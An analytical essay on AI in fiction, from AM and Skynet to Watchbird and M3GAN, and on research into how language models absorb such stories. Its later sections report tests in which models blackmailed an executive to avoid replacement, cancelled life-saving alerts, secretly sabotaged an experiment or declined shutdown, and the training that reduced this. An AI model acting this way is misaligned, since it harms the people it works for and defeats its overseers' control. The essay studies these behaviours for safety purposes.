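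The story also hints at imitation. Ted remarks that AM perfects its tortures as thoroughly as its inventors could have hoped, and those inventors had spent years teaching it to kill people. That training would explain AM's skill and perhaps its killing, but not why it keeps the last five people alive, since a war computer that was only continuing its job would have killed them too.

The ending makes AM's motive much easier to feel. Ted kills two of the others, a woman called Ellen kills a third, and Ted then kills her, which puts all four out of AM's reach. AM turns Ted into a soft, slow thing without a mouth so that he can't kill himself. He now has a mind and almost nothing he can do with it, which is roughly AM's position. Readers understand his horror at once because he used to have a human body, whereas AM never had one.

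### Two accounts of Skynet

Skynet barely appears in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes it to Sarah Connor while they hide from the killing machine it sent after her. It was a network of defence computers, connected to everything and trusted to run it all. "They say it got smart," he tells her. It then saw everyone as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them.

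Reese was born after the war, so he is repeating what others told him. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the account comes from a Terminator that the resistance has captured, reprogrammed and sent back to protect Sarah's son, John. Skynet takes over America's strategic defence on 4 August 1997, learns fast, and becomes self-aware 25 days later. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the Terminator says. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

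The new version gives Skynet a provocation and makes its operators partly to blame. It also comes from a machine that Skynet built, so it could be Skynet's side of the story. The two accounts can both be true if the attempt to shut Skynet down taught it that its own side was dangerous. Self-defence would still be a poor excuse for killing three billion people, though Skynet might argue that any survivor could try to shut it down again.

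In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have erased Skynet from history, but a different military computer, Legion, starts a war against humanity. Either armies keep making the same mistake, or the writers assume that a powerful computer will attack humanity once it becomes conscious.

### What waking up leaves out

Strictly speaking, a machine that becomes self-aware learns only that it exists and perhaps that people can switch it off. This knowledge doesn't by itself make the machine want anything. A computer that runs a lighthouse could know that the keeper is about to cut its power and not mind. If a story's machine wants to survive or hates people, something other than self-awareness has to explain why.

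Ellison explains AM's hatred as frustration, which works only if AM already had desires to frustrate. The first *Terminator* has a better explanation than it usually gets credit for. Skynet was built to find and destroy threats, so it didn't have to develop a desire to kill, only to count more people as threats. But its makers meant threats to the United States, and Reese doesn't explain why Skynet was protecting itself instead by the time it decided to exterminate humanity. The second film explains how Skynet came to be in danger, but not why it cared about its own survival.

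Audiences rarely notice the gap because every animal they have met tries to stay alive. Natural selection explains why animals do this, but it had no part in making Skynet.

### Agent Smith's disgust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, treats this as a basic error. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a section headed "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and uses Skynet and the agents in *The Matrix* (1999) as examples of "Evil Hollywood AI". The agents are programs that police a simulated world in which machines keep people captive. One of them, Agent Smith, tells a prisoner how much people disgust him.

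*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, finds two mistakes in the film's picture of machines disgusted by human illogic and emotion. The first, which it calls mechanomorphism, is to expect a thinking machine to be cold inside because a lawnmower is cold and hard outside. The second is anthropomorphism, since disgust at messy, emotional humans is itself a human emotion. The two mistakes contradict each other, but people can easily make both in one sentence.

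The supplement compares this with old magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. The artists probably had no theory of why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. They imagined being the alien but kept their own taste in women. Similarly, a writer who imagines being a computer that works all day without pay will feel resentful and attribute that feeling to the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that argument, though they agree with its conclusion that AI may well be deadly.

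Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue as their example of a mind without such feelings. A human chess player who lost all passion for the game and all desire to be the best would play badly. Deep Blue never had either, but it could still beat the world champion because it found its moves by a different method. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to have no feelings about people either, and to kill them as a side effect or as a step towards something else. It would understand its orders and know what people wanted, but it would not care.

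The charge is fair to AM, whose hatred has no source except the author's sense of how he would feel in its place. It is less fair to Agent Smith. He complains mainly about people's smell and the way they spread like a disease. He takes out his earpiece first, apparently so that the other agents won't hear, and when they come in, they ask what he is doing. His disgust seems peculiar to him, and he blames it on having to work among humans, so the film at least begins to explain it.

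Colossus fits neither stereotype very well. It isn't angry, but it isn't indifferent either, since it has plans to cure people's diseases.

### Drama for human readers

Isabella Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that critics who ask whether such machines are realistic misunderstand their purpose, because science fiction isn't a forecast. Writers want a dramatic story for a human audience, and the story determines what kind of AI they need, such as a robot that a human actor can play or a system that nobody can resist. She reads all-powerful computers, including Skynet and Colossus, as images of how helpless a single person feels against large structures, with echoes of dictatorship and colonial rule.

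This works well for *Colossus*. In 1970 most people already had no say in whether missiles would kill them, and the computer tells them that obeying a machine will hurt their pride less than obeying other humans. An essay on a University of Southern California site, also titled *Colossus*, interprets the film's two computers as a post-war generation rebelling against its parents. Adomonline's article *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* calls the first *Terminator* film a thriller, a love story and a satire on people's dependence on technology, and says it has "very little to say about AI itself".

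Yudkowsky would accept much of this. In 2001 he wrote that the most visibly dramatic plot is "the conflict of two human wills", and he traced stories about AI back to human social instincts. He and Hermann both object to people using these stories to predict what real machines will do, but they differ over what people should worry about instead. She thinks stories about rebellious machines distract the public from governments and companies that use AI to score, manipulate and watch people.

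Hermann's reply explains why Ellison wanted a machine that hates, but not why AM hates, which is also a fair question. She also goes too far when she says that "machines do not have intentions". If she only means that machines have no feelings about their goals, that makes little difference to someone playing chess against Deep Blue.

### Survival as a means to an end

The other reply to Yudkowsky's charge is that some machines would defend themselves even if they had no emotions. A machine that has a goal and can foresee being switched off has a reason to prevent it, whatever the goal is, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Sci-fi Interfaces finds several of these steps in Colossus, which improves its own reasoning and hardware, seizes weapons and uses murder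 to control people.

Colossus could resist being disconnected without fearing it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose it counts only violent deaths, and estimates that disconnection would create a one in ten chance of a war that kills a billion people. That is an average of 100 million deaths, so it would destroy a town of 100,000 people if doing so kept it running and ruled out the war. If it instead put the chance of war at one in 100,000, the average would be only 10,000 deaths, and the same reasoning would lead it to let people switch it off rather than destroy the town.

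The revised Skynet fits this argument better than the original because people really are trying to shut it down. But if its goal was to defend the United States, getting Russia to destroy the country would have defeated that goal. Its goal would have to be narrower, such as eliminating enemies, which it could keep doing after the country was gone. AM hardly fits the argument, because it has no further purpose that survival would serve, and it spends its time on five people who are no danger to it.

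The argument also implies that a machine will accept its own destruction when that serves its goal better, and *Terminator 2* ends with such a case. The Terminator has been reprogrammed to protect John Connor. Once the heroes have destroyed the other remains of Skynet's technology, it tells them that the last chip that could help anyone build Skynet is in its own head. Its programming prevents it from destroying itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into a vat of molten steel.

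## Machines that learn right and wrong: Watchbird, WarGames and Chiang's digients

The Terminator protects John Connor because the resistance reprogrammed it to. In other stories, the makers give a machine a rule or a goal and leave it to learn the rest as it works. This saves them from anticipating every case, but they don't know what the machine will learn.

### How the watchbirds widen "murder"

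In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), flying machines stop murders before they happen. A watchbird detects the unusual brain waves and chemical signs that most people give off when they are about to kill, then knocks the attacker down with an electric shock. Some killers give off no such signs, so birds that couldn't learn would stop only about seventy per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add learning circuits, and each bird sends whatever it learns to all the others.

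Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, is uneasy about these circuits, although he testified that the birds needed them. His chief engineer, Macintyre, reassures him by listing the five conditions built into every bird:

1. Its purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
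3. Most murderers give off the signs.
4. Some murderers don't.
5. The birds can find those by looking for whatever fits the definition of murder.

Macintyre thinks this is foolproof. The conditions never mention people, though, and the birds soon start to protect a great deal else.

| Whom the birds stop | Why this follows |
|---|---|
| A frightened thief about to shoot a grocer | He gives off the signs |
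| A hired killer who feels nothing | He gives off no signs, but he is about to do what other murderers did |
| A slaughterhouse worker, and guards at an execution | Cattle and prisoners are living organisms, and the definition has no exception for lawful killing |
| A farmer whipping his horse | The definition includes maltreatment |
| Hunters, fishermen and a man swatting a fly | If a cow counts, so do a deer, a fish and a fly |
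| Engineers switching off a watchbird | A watchbird does most of what living things do, and switching it off stops its functions |
| A surgeon starting an operation | Cutting is violence, and the definition ignores its purpose |
| A driver turning off his engine, or anyone turning off a radio | If a metal thing that runs is alive, so are cars and radios |
| Farmers ploughing or harvesting, and rabbits eating vegetables | The Earth and its plants are alive too, and a murderer needn't be human |

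The birds learn very little in the early steps. The definition covered cattle from the first day, and the birds only had to come across a slaughterhouse to act on it. Macintyre admits everyone had assumed the birds would think like people.

The most important step is when the birds count themselves as alive. Gelsen works out that when one factory switched off some of its birds, the rest compared this with what they knew about murder. Nobody had told them that they weren't living organisms. From then on, they refuse to return to the factory for their weekly check, because the order to protect life is stronger than the order to return. Sheckley thus explains how a machine without feelings could come to defend itself, which neither *Terminator* film explains about Skynet. The birds protect themselves because they count themselves among the possible victims, not in order to go on working, as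 Colossus might.

After that, the birds reason by resemblance. A car is made of metal and runs, as they do, so they protect it too. Each new case closely resembles the last, but the birds never compare the car with the people their makers wanted to protect. This is over-extension, in which a learner applies a rule to cases that only look like the ones it fits. Small children do it when they call every four-legged animal a dog, but somebody usually corrects them.

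*Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a short review from the University of Sydney, attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with "absolute literal-mindedness". This explanation fits the slaughterhouse and the surgeon. It fits the radio less well, because no literal reading of "living organism" includes a radio, and by then the birds are interpreting their rule much too loosely.

The birds also become more violent. Their instructions let them kill a murderer if all other means fail, and they conclude that other means have failed because murder has increased enormously since they started work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town had 100 attempted murders a week and the birds cut this to 25. They then begin to count fish, flies and radios as victims, and find another 10,000 attempts a week. The total is now about a hundred times the original, so mild shocks seem useless, but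 the birds used different definitions of murder for the two totals. Ordinary murder has risen as well, because they are too busy guarding cars and spiders' victims to stop it.

A watchbird that counts itself alive and electrocutes a rabbit is a murderer by its own definition. Its permission to kill murderers presumably covers this, but in Star Trek, Kirk uses a weaker argument to persuade Nomad to destroy itself. The watchbirds ignore starvation because it isn't an act of violence. Cattle starve in their pens, and farmers die trying to bring in the harvest.

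### The Hawks

Macintyre and the other engineers design a second machine, the Hawk, to hunt the watchbirds. It is faster, better armoured and quicker to learn than they are, and it also acts without human control. Because the engineers are in a hurry, they leave out any circuit that would restrict it. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and Macintyre has no answer. At the end of the story, a Hawk that has been killing metal organisms discovers that there are other kinds of organisms and concludes that it must kill them too.

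The Hawk's list of targets grows in the same way as the list of things the watchbird protects, but the results should be worse. When they mistake a radio for a living thing, the watchbird will try to save it, while the Hawk will destroy it and may then kill its owner.

Gelsen himself proposes letting the watchbirds wear out, which would take six months to a year. He may be right about the Hawks, but parts of the country already have famine, and he doesn't say what people would eat in the meantime. Nobody at the meeting suggests a slower machine under human control, though it would have been worth discussing.

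### Joshua learns when to give up

John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) begins with a surprise drill in which many air force officers refuse to turn the keys that would launch their missiles. Engineers respond by replacing them with a computer that runs simulated wars all day and learns from the results. Its designer, Stephen Falken, calls it Joshua, after his dead son. David Lightman, a teenager looking for computer games, connects to it by accident and chooses one called Global Thermonuclear War. Joshua shows the military a Soviet attack that isn't happening. When they hold back from retaliating, it starts searching for the launch codes to fire the missiles itself.

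In *WarGames*, the computer Joshua is playing to win, not acting out of anger or fear. According to Movie Mistakes' page of dialogue from the film, David asks it whether this is a game or real, and it replies, "What's the difference?" The question is reasonable for a computer that has only encountered cities as figures in a simulation.

Falken wanted computers to learn from mistakes that would be disastrous if people made them. He tells David that he never managed to teach Joshua futility, the idea that "there's a time when you should just give up". At the end, he and David set Joshua to play noughts and crosses against itself. Two players who make no mistakes will always draw, and Joshua gets one draw after another. It then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds that none produces a winner, and gives up the missiles, calling war a strange game in which "the only winning move is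 not to play".

Joshua seems to reason that some games can't be won against a good opponent, that nuclear war is one of them, and that it therefore shouldn't play. The last step needs another premise, because noughts and crosses can't be won against a good opponent either, and a draw does no harm. If Joshua gave a drawn war and no war the same score, it would have no reason to prefer peace, so it must also count its own side's destruction as a loss.

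Suppose a win scores 10, no war scores 0, and a war that destroys both sides scores −100. Every plan Joshua tries scores −100, so its best choice is not to play. Now suppose somebody builds a perfect missile shield, and one plan destroys the Soviet Union while America survives. That plan scores 10, so by this scoring Joshua should launch, even though the launch would kill millions of people. Joshua has learned only that it can't win, which is no longer true once the shield exists. A person who had learned that killing those people was wrong would refuse to launch with or without the shield.

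Some of the officers in the opening drill may have refused for that reason, and the engineers treat their refusal as a fault in the system. Joshua eventually refuses too, but its refusal depends on the results of its simulations. Its goal never changes. It wants to win when David first connects to it, and after giving up on war it offers Falken a game of chess.

The film's lesson works better on the generals than on Joshua, because the generals already care whether cities survive. Showing them that nobody can win a nuclear war gives them a good reason not to start one. Joshua may not even have learned the difference between a war and a game. If it hasn't, it has also given up simulated wars, which were harmless and which it was built to run.

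### Bringing up a digient

Joshua learns its lesson in a few minutes, but the characters in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) spend more than ten years educating a few digital creatures and still don't consider the work finished.

A company called Blue Gamma sells these creatures, known as digients, as pets that can learn to talk. They live in a virtual world and look like baby animals or small robots. They start out knowing almost nothing, because the company believes that "experience is the best teacher" and leaves the teaching to its customers. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains the company's own digients, and Derek Brooks designs their faces. When Blue Gamma closes, Ana adopts a digient called Jax, and Derek adopts two, Marco and Polo.

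The Cultural Gutter (2010), reviewing the novella, says its main idea is that useful intelligence comes only from experience, which nobody can compress. Chiang supports this by having people try several shortcuts. In one, researchers put copies of literate digients on private islands with plenty of books and teaching software, and run them at high speed without human company. The digients keep to their school timetable for a while out of habit, then drift into playing all day and lose the skills they had. The researchers blame a gap in the digients' genome, the code from which they grow, but Derek thinks the digients failed because nobody raised them, and compares them to feral children.

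Another company breeds digients with obsessive, unsociable personalities, so that they will study happily on their own. These do better at maths tests than digients who have had far more human attention. But when Jax meets one called Drayta, an expert at logic puzzles, all it can say to him is that it wants to solve puzzles. A digient of the same breed, Andro, makes a very good personal assistant to the man who trained him. But when a software firm tries out copies of Andro, they pine for their first owner and won't work for anybody else.

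Chiang invented these results, so they explain his view but don't prove it. The copies also limit the claim. Nobody can install judgement until a digient has acquired it, but once somebody has spent years raising that digient, anyone with a copy gets the same judgement without repeating the work. Andro's copies suggest that a copy keeps the original's attachments as well as its skills.

Learning right from wrong is just as slow. One owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging another who has fallen over and is crying. Natasha then pushes a third digient over, hugs him when he cries, and looks round for praise. She has learned that hugging a crying digient earns praise without understanding why.

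Blue Gamma's customers can deal with this by restoring a digient to an earlier saved state. One owner does so twice when her digient becomes disobedient, and both times it becomes disobedient again. Ana warns her that she could spend months on a digient that never gets any older. Later, Marco and Polo have a terrible quarrel and ask Derek to restore them to the week before it. He refuses, though he isn't sure he's right. Restoring them would make them friends again, but they would learn nothing about making up.

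### Money, neglect and cruelty

Whether a digient gets an education depends on money. Blue Gamma charges for the digients' food, so the company needs owners to keep them running. The digients become more demanding as they grow up, and many owners tire of them and suspend them. The company tries a breed that will stay docile for ever, but too few people buy it. Years later, the virtual world where the digients live closes. A large company could afford to move them to its successor, but only about twenty owners are left to pay for it. Jax loses most of his friends and becomes bored and restless in Ana's apartment.

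The digients learn about money too. When Ana tells Jax that people pay her to play with other digients, he asks for a job so that he can pay her to play with him. Marco begs from strangers, knowing that they will refuse and complain to Derek. He wants Derek to see the advantage of letting him become a legal corporation with his own account, as another digient has. Marco understands well how other people will react, but he doesn't quite show the judgement Derek was hoping for.

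Neglect can be ordinary. One customer complains that his digient doesn't respond to him as well as other people's do. His avatar is a shower of gold coins without a face, so the digient has no expressions to learn from. Derek explains this, but the man refuses to change the avatar because he paid good money for it.

Blue Gamma equips its digients with circuits that block severe pain, so that sadists won't want them. Hackers bypass the circuits, torture a stolen copy of somebody's digient and publish the video. Jax and his friends see it and are distressed. Many owners can't bear to think about such copies and suspend their digients permanently, so even digients that nobody has hurt lose their chance to grow up.

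Frankenstein's creature was also educated and then treated cruelly, and he took revenge, but Chiang's digients don't. The abandoned ones on the islands, most of them another company's breed, are aimless but not aggressive enough to become savage. Blue Gamma bred its own digients, including Jax, Marco and Polo, for good temper. Ana reported any digient that seemed especially resentful, and the company left its genome out of the next generation. Experience may be the best teacher, but the company had already selected digients that were unlikely to learn hatred from it.

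### M3GAN and Judge Maddox

In Gerard Johnstone's film *M3GAN* (2022), Gemma, a toy designer, becomes responsible for her eight-year-old niece, Cady, when Cady's parents die. She doesn't know how to talk to Cady, so she finishes building M3GAN, a robot doll, to keep her company. M3GAN learns quickly and protects Cady from anything the doll considers a threat. She kills a dog that has attacked them both, then tears off a bully's ear and chases him into the road, where a car kills him. Next she kills the dog's owner, who has been harassing the family. Finally, she tries to get rid of Gemma and look after Cady alone.

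M3GAN's idea of a threat widens much as the watchbirds' idea of murder does. But the watchbirds never hide anything, and M3GAN stages two deaths as a murder and suicide and appears to have wiped her video records, so she evidently knows that people would object. The film assumes that a machine can learn what people think is wrong without coming to care about it, which is reasonable enough. The film explains her possessiveness less well, since a robot that wanted only to keep Cady safe might have decided that Cady needed her aunt.

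In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), M3GAN has survived as a program in Gemma's house. She tells Cady that she regrets what she did, and Cady asks her to help because it is right, not because she is programmed to. Gemma is sensibly cautious and at first gives M3GAN only a small, harmless toy robot for a body. Later M3GAN gives up her body to stop a military android, AMELIA, though she turns out to have kept a backup. The film's premise is that a machine can learn conscience from people who matter to it.

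The sequel is less careful with its other machines. A campaigner against AI secretly controls AMELIA and makes her appear to rebel in order to frighten governments. After restarting, she does become self-aware and wants to exterminate humanity, as if self-awareness led to that wish. She plans to merge with an AI from the 1980s that has become immensely capable after decades of learning while locked away. In Chiang's novella, by contrast, digients left to themselves forget how to use their schoolbooks.

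In Timur Bekmambetov's *Mercy* (2026), set in Los Angeles in 2029, an AI judge called Maddox tries Chris Raven, a detective accused of murdering his wife. Raven has ninety minutes to bring his probability of guilt down from 97.5 to 92 per cent, or the chair he is sitting in will kill him. The law doesn't allow an AI to take a human life, so the chair is set off by a timer that Maddox doesn't control, and Maddox can let him die by doing nothing, as the watchbirds let the cattle starve.

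Raven is innocent, and he uses Maddox's access to cameras, phones and records to prove it. He and Maddox also discover that the first man the court executed was probably innocent. Raven's partner, Jaq, had hidden the phone that supported the man's alibi, because she wanted the new court to look like a success. At the end, Raven and Maddox agree that humans and AIs both make mistakes and have to learn from them.

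The film assumes that an AI judge will be fair once it has all the evidence. That puts too much of the blame on Jaq and too little on the court. Even if Maddox's percentages were accurate, one in forty of the people who scored 97.5 per cent would be innocent, and at just over 92 per cent it would be nearly one in twelve. Better evidence would change individual scores, but it would not determine how many innocent people a court may kill, which the court's designers had already decided.

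### Designers, teachers and data

The characters in "Watchbird" disagree about who is to blame. The policemen blame scientists, and one of the manufacturers blames the government, which had ordered the birds. Macintyre thinks the conditions needed more exceptions. Gelsen replies that people couldn't write the exceptions without knowing exactly what murder is, and why, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need watchbirds. That last claim is doubtful, since a definition doesn't stop murderers. Gelsen finally blames himself and everyone else.

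Gemma can't blame a teacher, because she designed M3GAN and then left her to bring up Cady with very little supervision. In Chiang's novella, the owners do the teaching, but Chiang doesn't blame them much for giving up. Even the company hadn't known how demanding the digients would become. The man with the gold coins has less of an excuse, since Derek told him what was wrong.

Natasha made a mistake similar to the watchbirds' when she pushed another digient over. But she did it on a playground in front of her owner, who could correct her the next day. A watchbird passes each mistake to thousands of others at once, and nobody supervises them.

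Gelsen got an early warning when Macintyre told him that a bird had knocked out a slaughterhouse worker. He answered that the meat packers should use machines instead, since he had never liked that business. He considered whether the circuits needed adjustment only after Macintyre had left, and quickly decided that they wouldn't need much.

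## Language models that have read the stories

The watchbirds learned from what they saw happening below them, but language models learn mainly from what people have written. That writing includes many stories in which a computer like HAL or Skynet turns on its makers. A model that copies what it reads might therefore go wrong partly because people have imagined artificial minds going wrong.

In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts training an AI called HQU and goes out for the night. HQU practises on many games and tasks, including predicting text, and changes in whatever way earns it more reward. During the night it comes to think of itself as an agent in a world. It then reads a passage from an old website about AIs that seem safe at first and later turn on people to make paperclips.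 The passage is a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy. MoogleBook had censored politically sensitive terms in the training text, but apparently nobody had thought to censor "paperclip".

HQU sees that Clippy's circumstances match its own and gives itself a 0.001 per cent chance of being Clippy. It knows that the passage is fiction, but also that people write fiction about real things. It imagines Clippy seizing the computers that control its reward and turning the reward up, which would earn far more than any task ever has. Even a tiny chance of that seems worth pursuing, so HQU begins to favour the actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack. It treats this change as more evidence that it is Clippy. Its estimate climbs to 0.1 per cent and keeps rising, and HQU breaks out of the company's computers. About a week later, it is ready to turn people into grey goo.

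Invented figures show how HQU's estimate of the chance that it is Clippy reinforces itself. Suppose HQU does something that Clippy would be ten times as likely to do as a safe AI. Its estimate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A second such action raises it to about 1 in 1,000, which is Branwen's 0.1 per cent. The reasoning is faulty, since HQU did both things only because it was already wondering whether it was Clippy.

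Damon, the robot in *R.U.R.* who told Alquist to read history books, had read about things people did, whereas HQU copies something nobody has ever done, from a text its author probably meant as a warning. But imitation doesn't explain everything in the story. HQU already wanted reward above all else, because MoogleBook built it that way, and it had worked out that its reward was a piece of software like others it could manipulate. It would get the same reward for seizing that software whatever it called itself. It might have reached the same plan without the website, though perhaps later.

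### From continuing text to answering questions

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, a stage they call pretraining. By the end of it, the model can continue almost any text in a suitable way. If somebody gives it the first half of a recipe, it will write the second half. If somebody gives it a story in which a lighthouse keeper reaches for the switch and the computer begins to speak, it will write what computers in stories usually say at such moments, and they rarely agree to be switched off.

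A model at this stage isn't much use as an assistant. It may answer a question with five more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper, so developers train it further. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* divides this later training into two parts. In one, developers reinforce answers that fit the values they want, such as honesty and refusing to explain how to make bombs. In the other, the model practises on problems with correct answers, such as programming tasks, and developers reinforce whatever works.

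Even then, the model is in a sense still continuing a text in which one character is an AI assistant. The later training covers much of how that character behaves, but it can't cover every situation. When it doesn't, the model may fall back on what it has read about AIs.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) points out that most research on making models behave well assumes that pretraining produces a fairly neutral model, which gets its values later. Stories about a fall from impartiality begin with the same assumption. If that assumption is wrong, a language model starts out able to play a great many characters, including murderers, rather than empty like Čapek's robot typist Sulla.

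### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests in which models from several companies worked on their own inside a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read the firm's e-mail and discovered that it would soon be shut down and replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to Lawfare, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs when its replacement would have different goals. In another scenario, it controlled the firm's emergency alerts, and in about two thirds of runs it cancelled alerts that would have saved a man's life. Lawfare adds that the models behaved like this at least when they had reason to think ethical alternatives would fail.

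The blog post *Claude is HAL* compares Claude to HAL, who also learns from a private conversation that his colleagues mean to disconnect him and also turns on them. But the reasons the models wrote down sound more like Colossus. One model, which had instructions to serve American interests, reasoned that its shutdown would "permanently end that capability" and that it therefore had to act. It called blackmail an ethical grey area, then went ahead because the stakes were high.

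That reasoning doesn't require any science fiction, since the testers had supplied both the goal and the threat. A science fiction writer made this argument in a comment on Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. He thinks AIs behave badly both in stories and in reality because it makes sense from their point of view.

Nothing corrupted Claude Opus 4 during the test. It would presumably have behaved the same way on the day Anthropic finished training it, so its calm manner in ordinary conversation was a poor guide to how it would respond to an emailed threat.

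The philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) argues that researchers project unexamined ideas like "intention", "persona" and even "feelings" onto the models in such tests, and that this affects both how they design the tests and how they read the results. Her warning is fair, particularly about feelings. But a motive doesn't require feelings, and blackmail can harm an executive whether the threat comes from a fear of death or from a habit of completing stories.

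### A gap in the safety training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

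Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user. In the blackmail test, Claude worked alone with tools for reading and sending e-mail, and nothing in its safety training closely resembled that. Kutasov and colleagues also found that further training with rewards made their models behave better, although the first two explanations imply that it would make them behave worse. This is stronger evidence against the first explanation than the second, because the experiment used the part of the reward training that Anthropic aimed at harmlessness.

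Kutasov and colleagues think Claude interpreted the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They say Claude "most likely learned" those expectations from science fiction.

News headlines instead presented science fiction as the cause of the behaviour. They included Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, whose full version gave the portrayal of AIs in science fiction as the reason. Anthropic had encouraged this interpretation with a statement, quoted by Ars Technica, that traced the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description is broader than science fiction, since it would include news reports, forum posts and research papers.

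The two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose an actor finds a page missing from his script and fills in with a speech from a gangster film. He improvises because the page is missing, but he sounds like a gangster because of the films he has seen. Without those films, he would still have had to say something, and it might have been just as bad. Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence that models improvise to fill a gap, but their evidence that science fiction shapes what the models say is more indirect.

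### What changed Claude's behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research, and varied only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. IFLScience describes the effect as a slightly higher rate of blackmail under names such as Alex, but the experiment measured sabotage, and Kutasov and colleagues call the increase significant.

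If the misbehaviour followed from the AI's goal alone, a new name should have made no difference. The result therefore suggests that the model was partly playing a character, and that its safety training was tied to one character in particular. It doesn't show where the other characters' misbehaviour came from. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

To test whether better stories would help, the researchers then had one model write fiction about AIs that behave as Claude's constitution requires. The constitution is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. The stories were clearly fictional, and none of them targeted the situations in the tests. The researchers took another model that had been through pretraining but had not yet learned to be an assistant. They trained it on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, roughly as much text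 as a hundred novels, and then gave it some ordinary training in conversation. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had the same training in conversation but no stories.

A larger dataset, which combined documents about the constitution with stories about good AIs, had a greater effect, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. These figures come from experimental models, so the 65 per cent isn't comparable with the 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The figures also don't measure how much of the improvement came from the stories.

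In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to their existing documents, and misbehaviour fell further, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories were just about a difficult conversation. Their narrators describe how an AI sets limits, handles self-criticism and stays calm. The researchers suspect that this sort of good mental health matters, but they admit that any stories about kind AIs might have worked just as well.

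Training on examples of ethical reasoning worked better than training on stories. The researchers wrote thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do it. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime, misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The first set of examples worked roughly like Natasha's lesson in Chiang's novella, which taught her that hugging earns praise but not why.

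Conversations in which a person asks Claude for advice on an ethical problem reduced misbehaviour the most for the amount of text used. The AI in these conversations has no dilemma of its own and nothing to gain. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 1 per cent, matching the lowest rate the researchers got with 28 times as much text about AIs resisting temptation. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 per cent.

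This supports the explanation about gaps, since a small amount of good training in ethics closed much of the gap. It is weaker evidence for the explanation about science fiction, because good stories might improve a model whatever had made it bad, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The direct test would have been to remove the old stories from Claude's training text and start again, which Anthropic didn't do and which would have been very expensive.

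The company used these methods on Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, and Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But models still misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found several. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on AI and then secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most of them sometimes did so openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by such figures, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

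### HAL and the man in the desert

Influence functions are a more direct way to investigate which texts lie behind a model's reply. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how the probability of a given reply would change if a particular passage had slightly more weight in the training text. A passage has a strong influence on the reply if the added weight would raise that probability a lot.

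One of the replies came from an early version of Claude. Somebody told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It did not consent, and said that it enjoyed living and learning and would like to go on as long as possible.

For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the most influential passage the researchers found was about HAL. In the passage, from Clarke's novel *2010*, HAL counts down to the launch that will leave him behind, says that he enjoys working with people, and asks why Chandra can't stay. The second passage, which had no AI in it, was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who comes face to face with a snake. Another influential passage described a day of chronic illness as an argument between the sufferer's brain, bowels and other body parts. For a much smaller model, the top passages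 were unrelated to the question and only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

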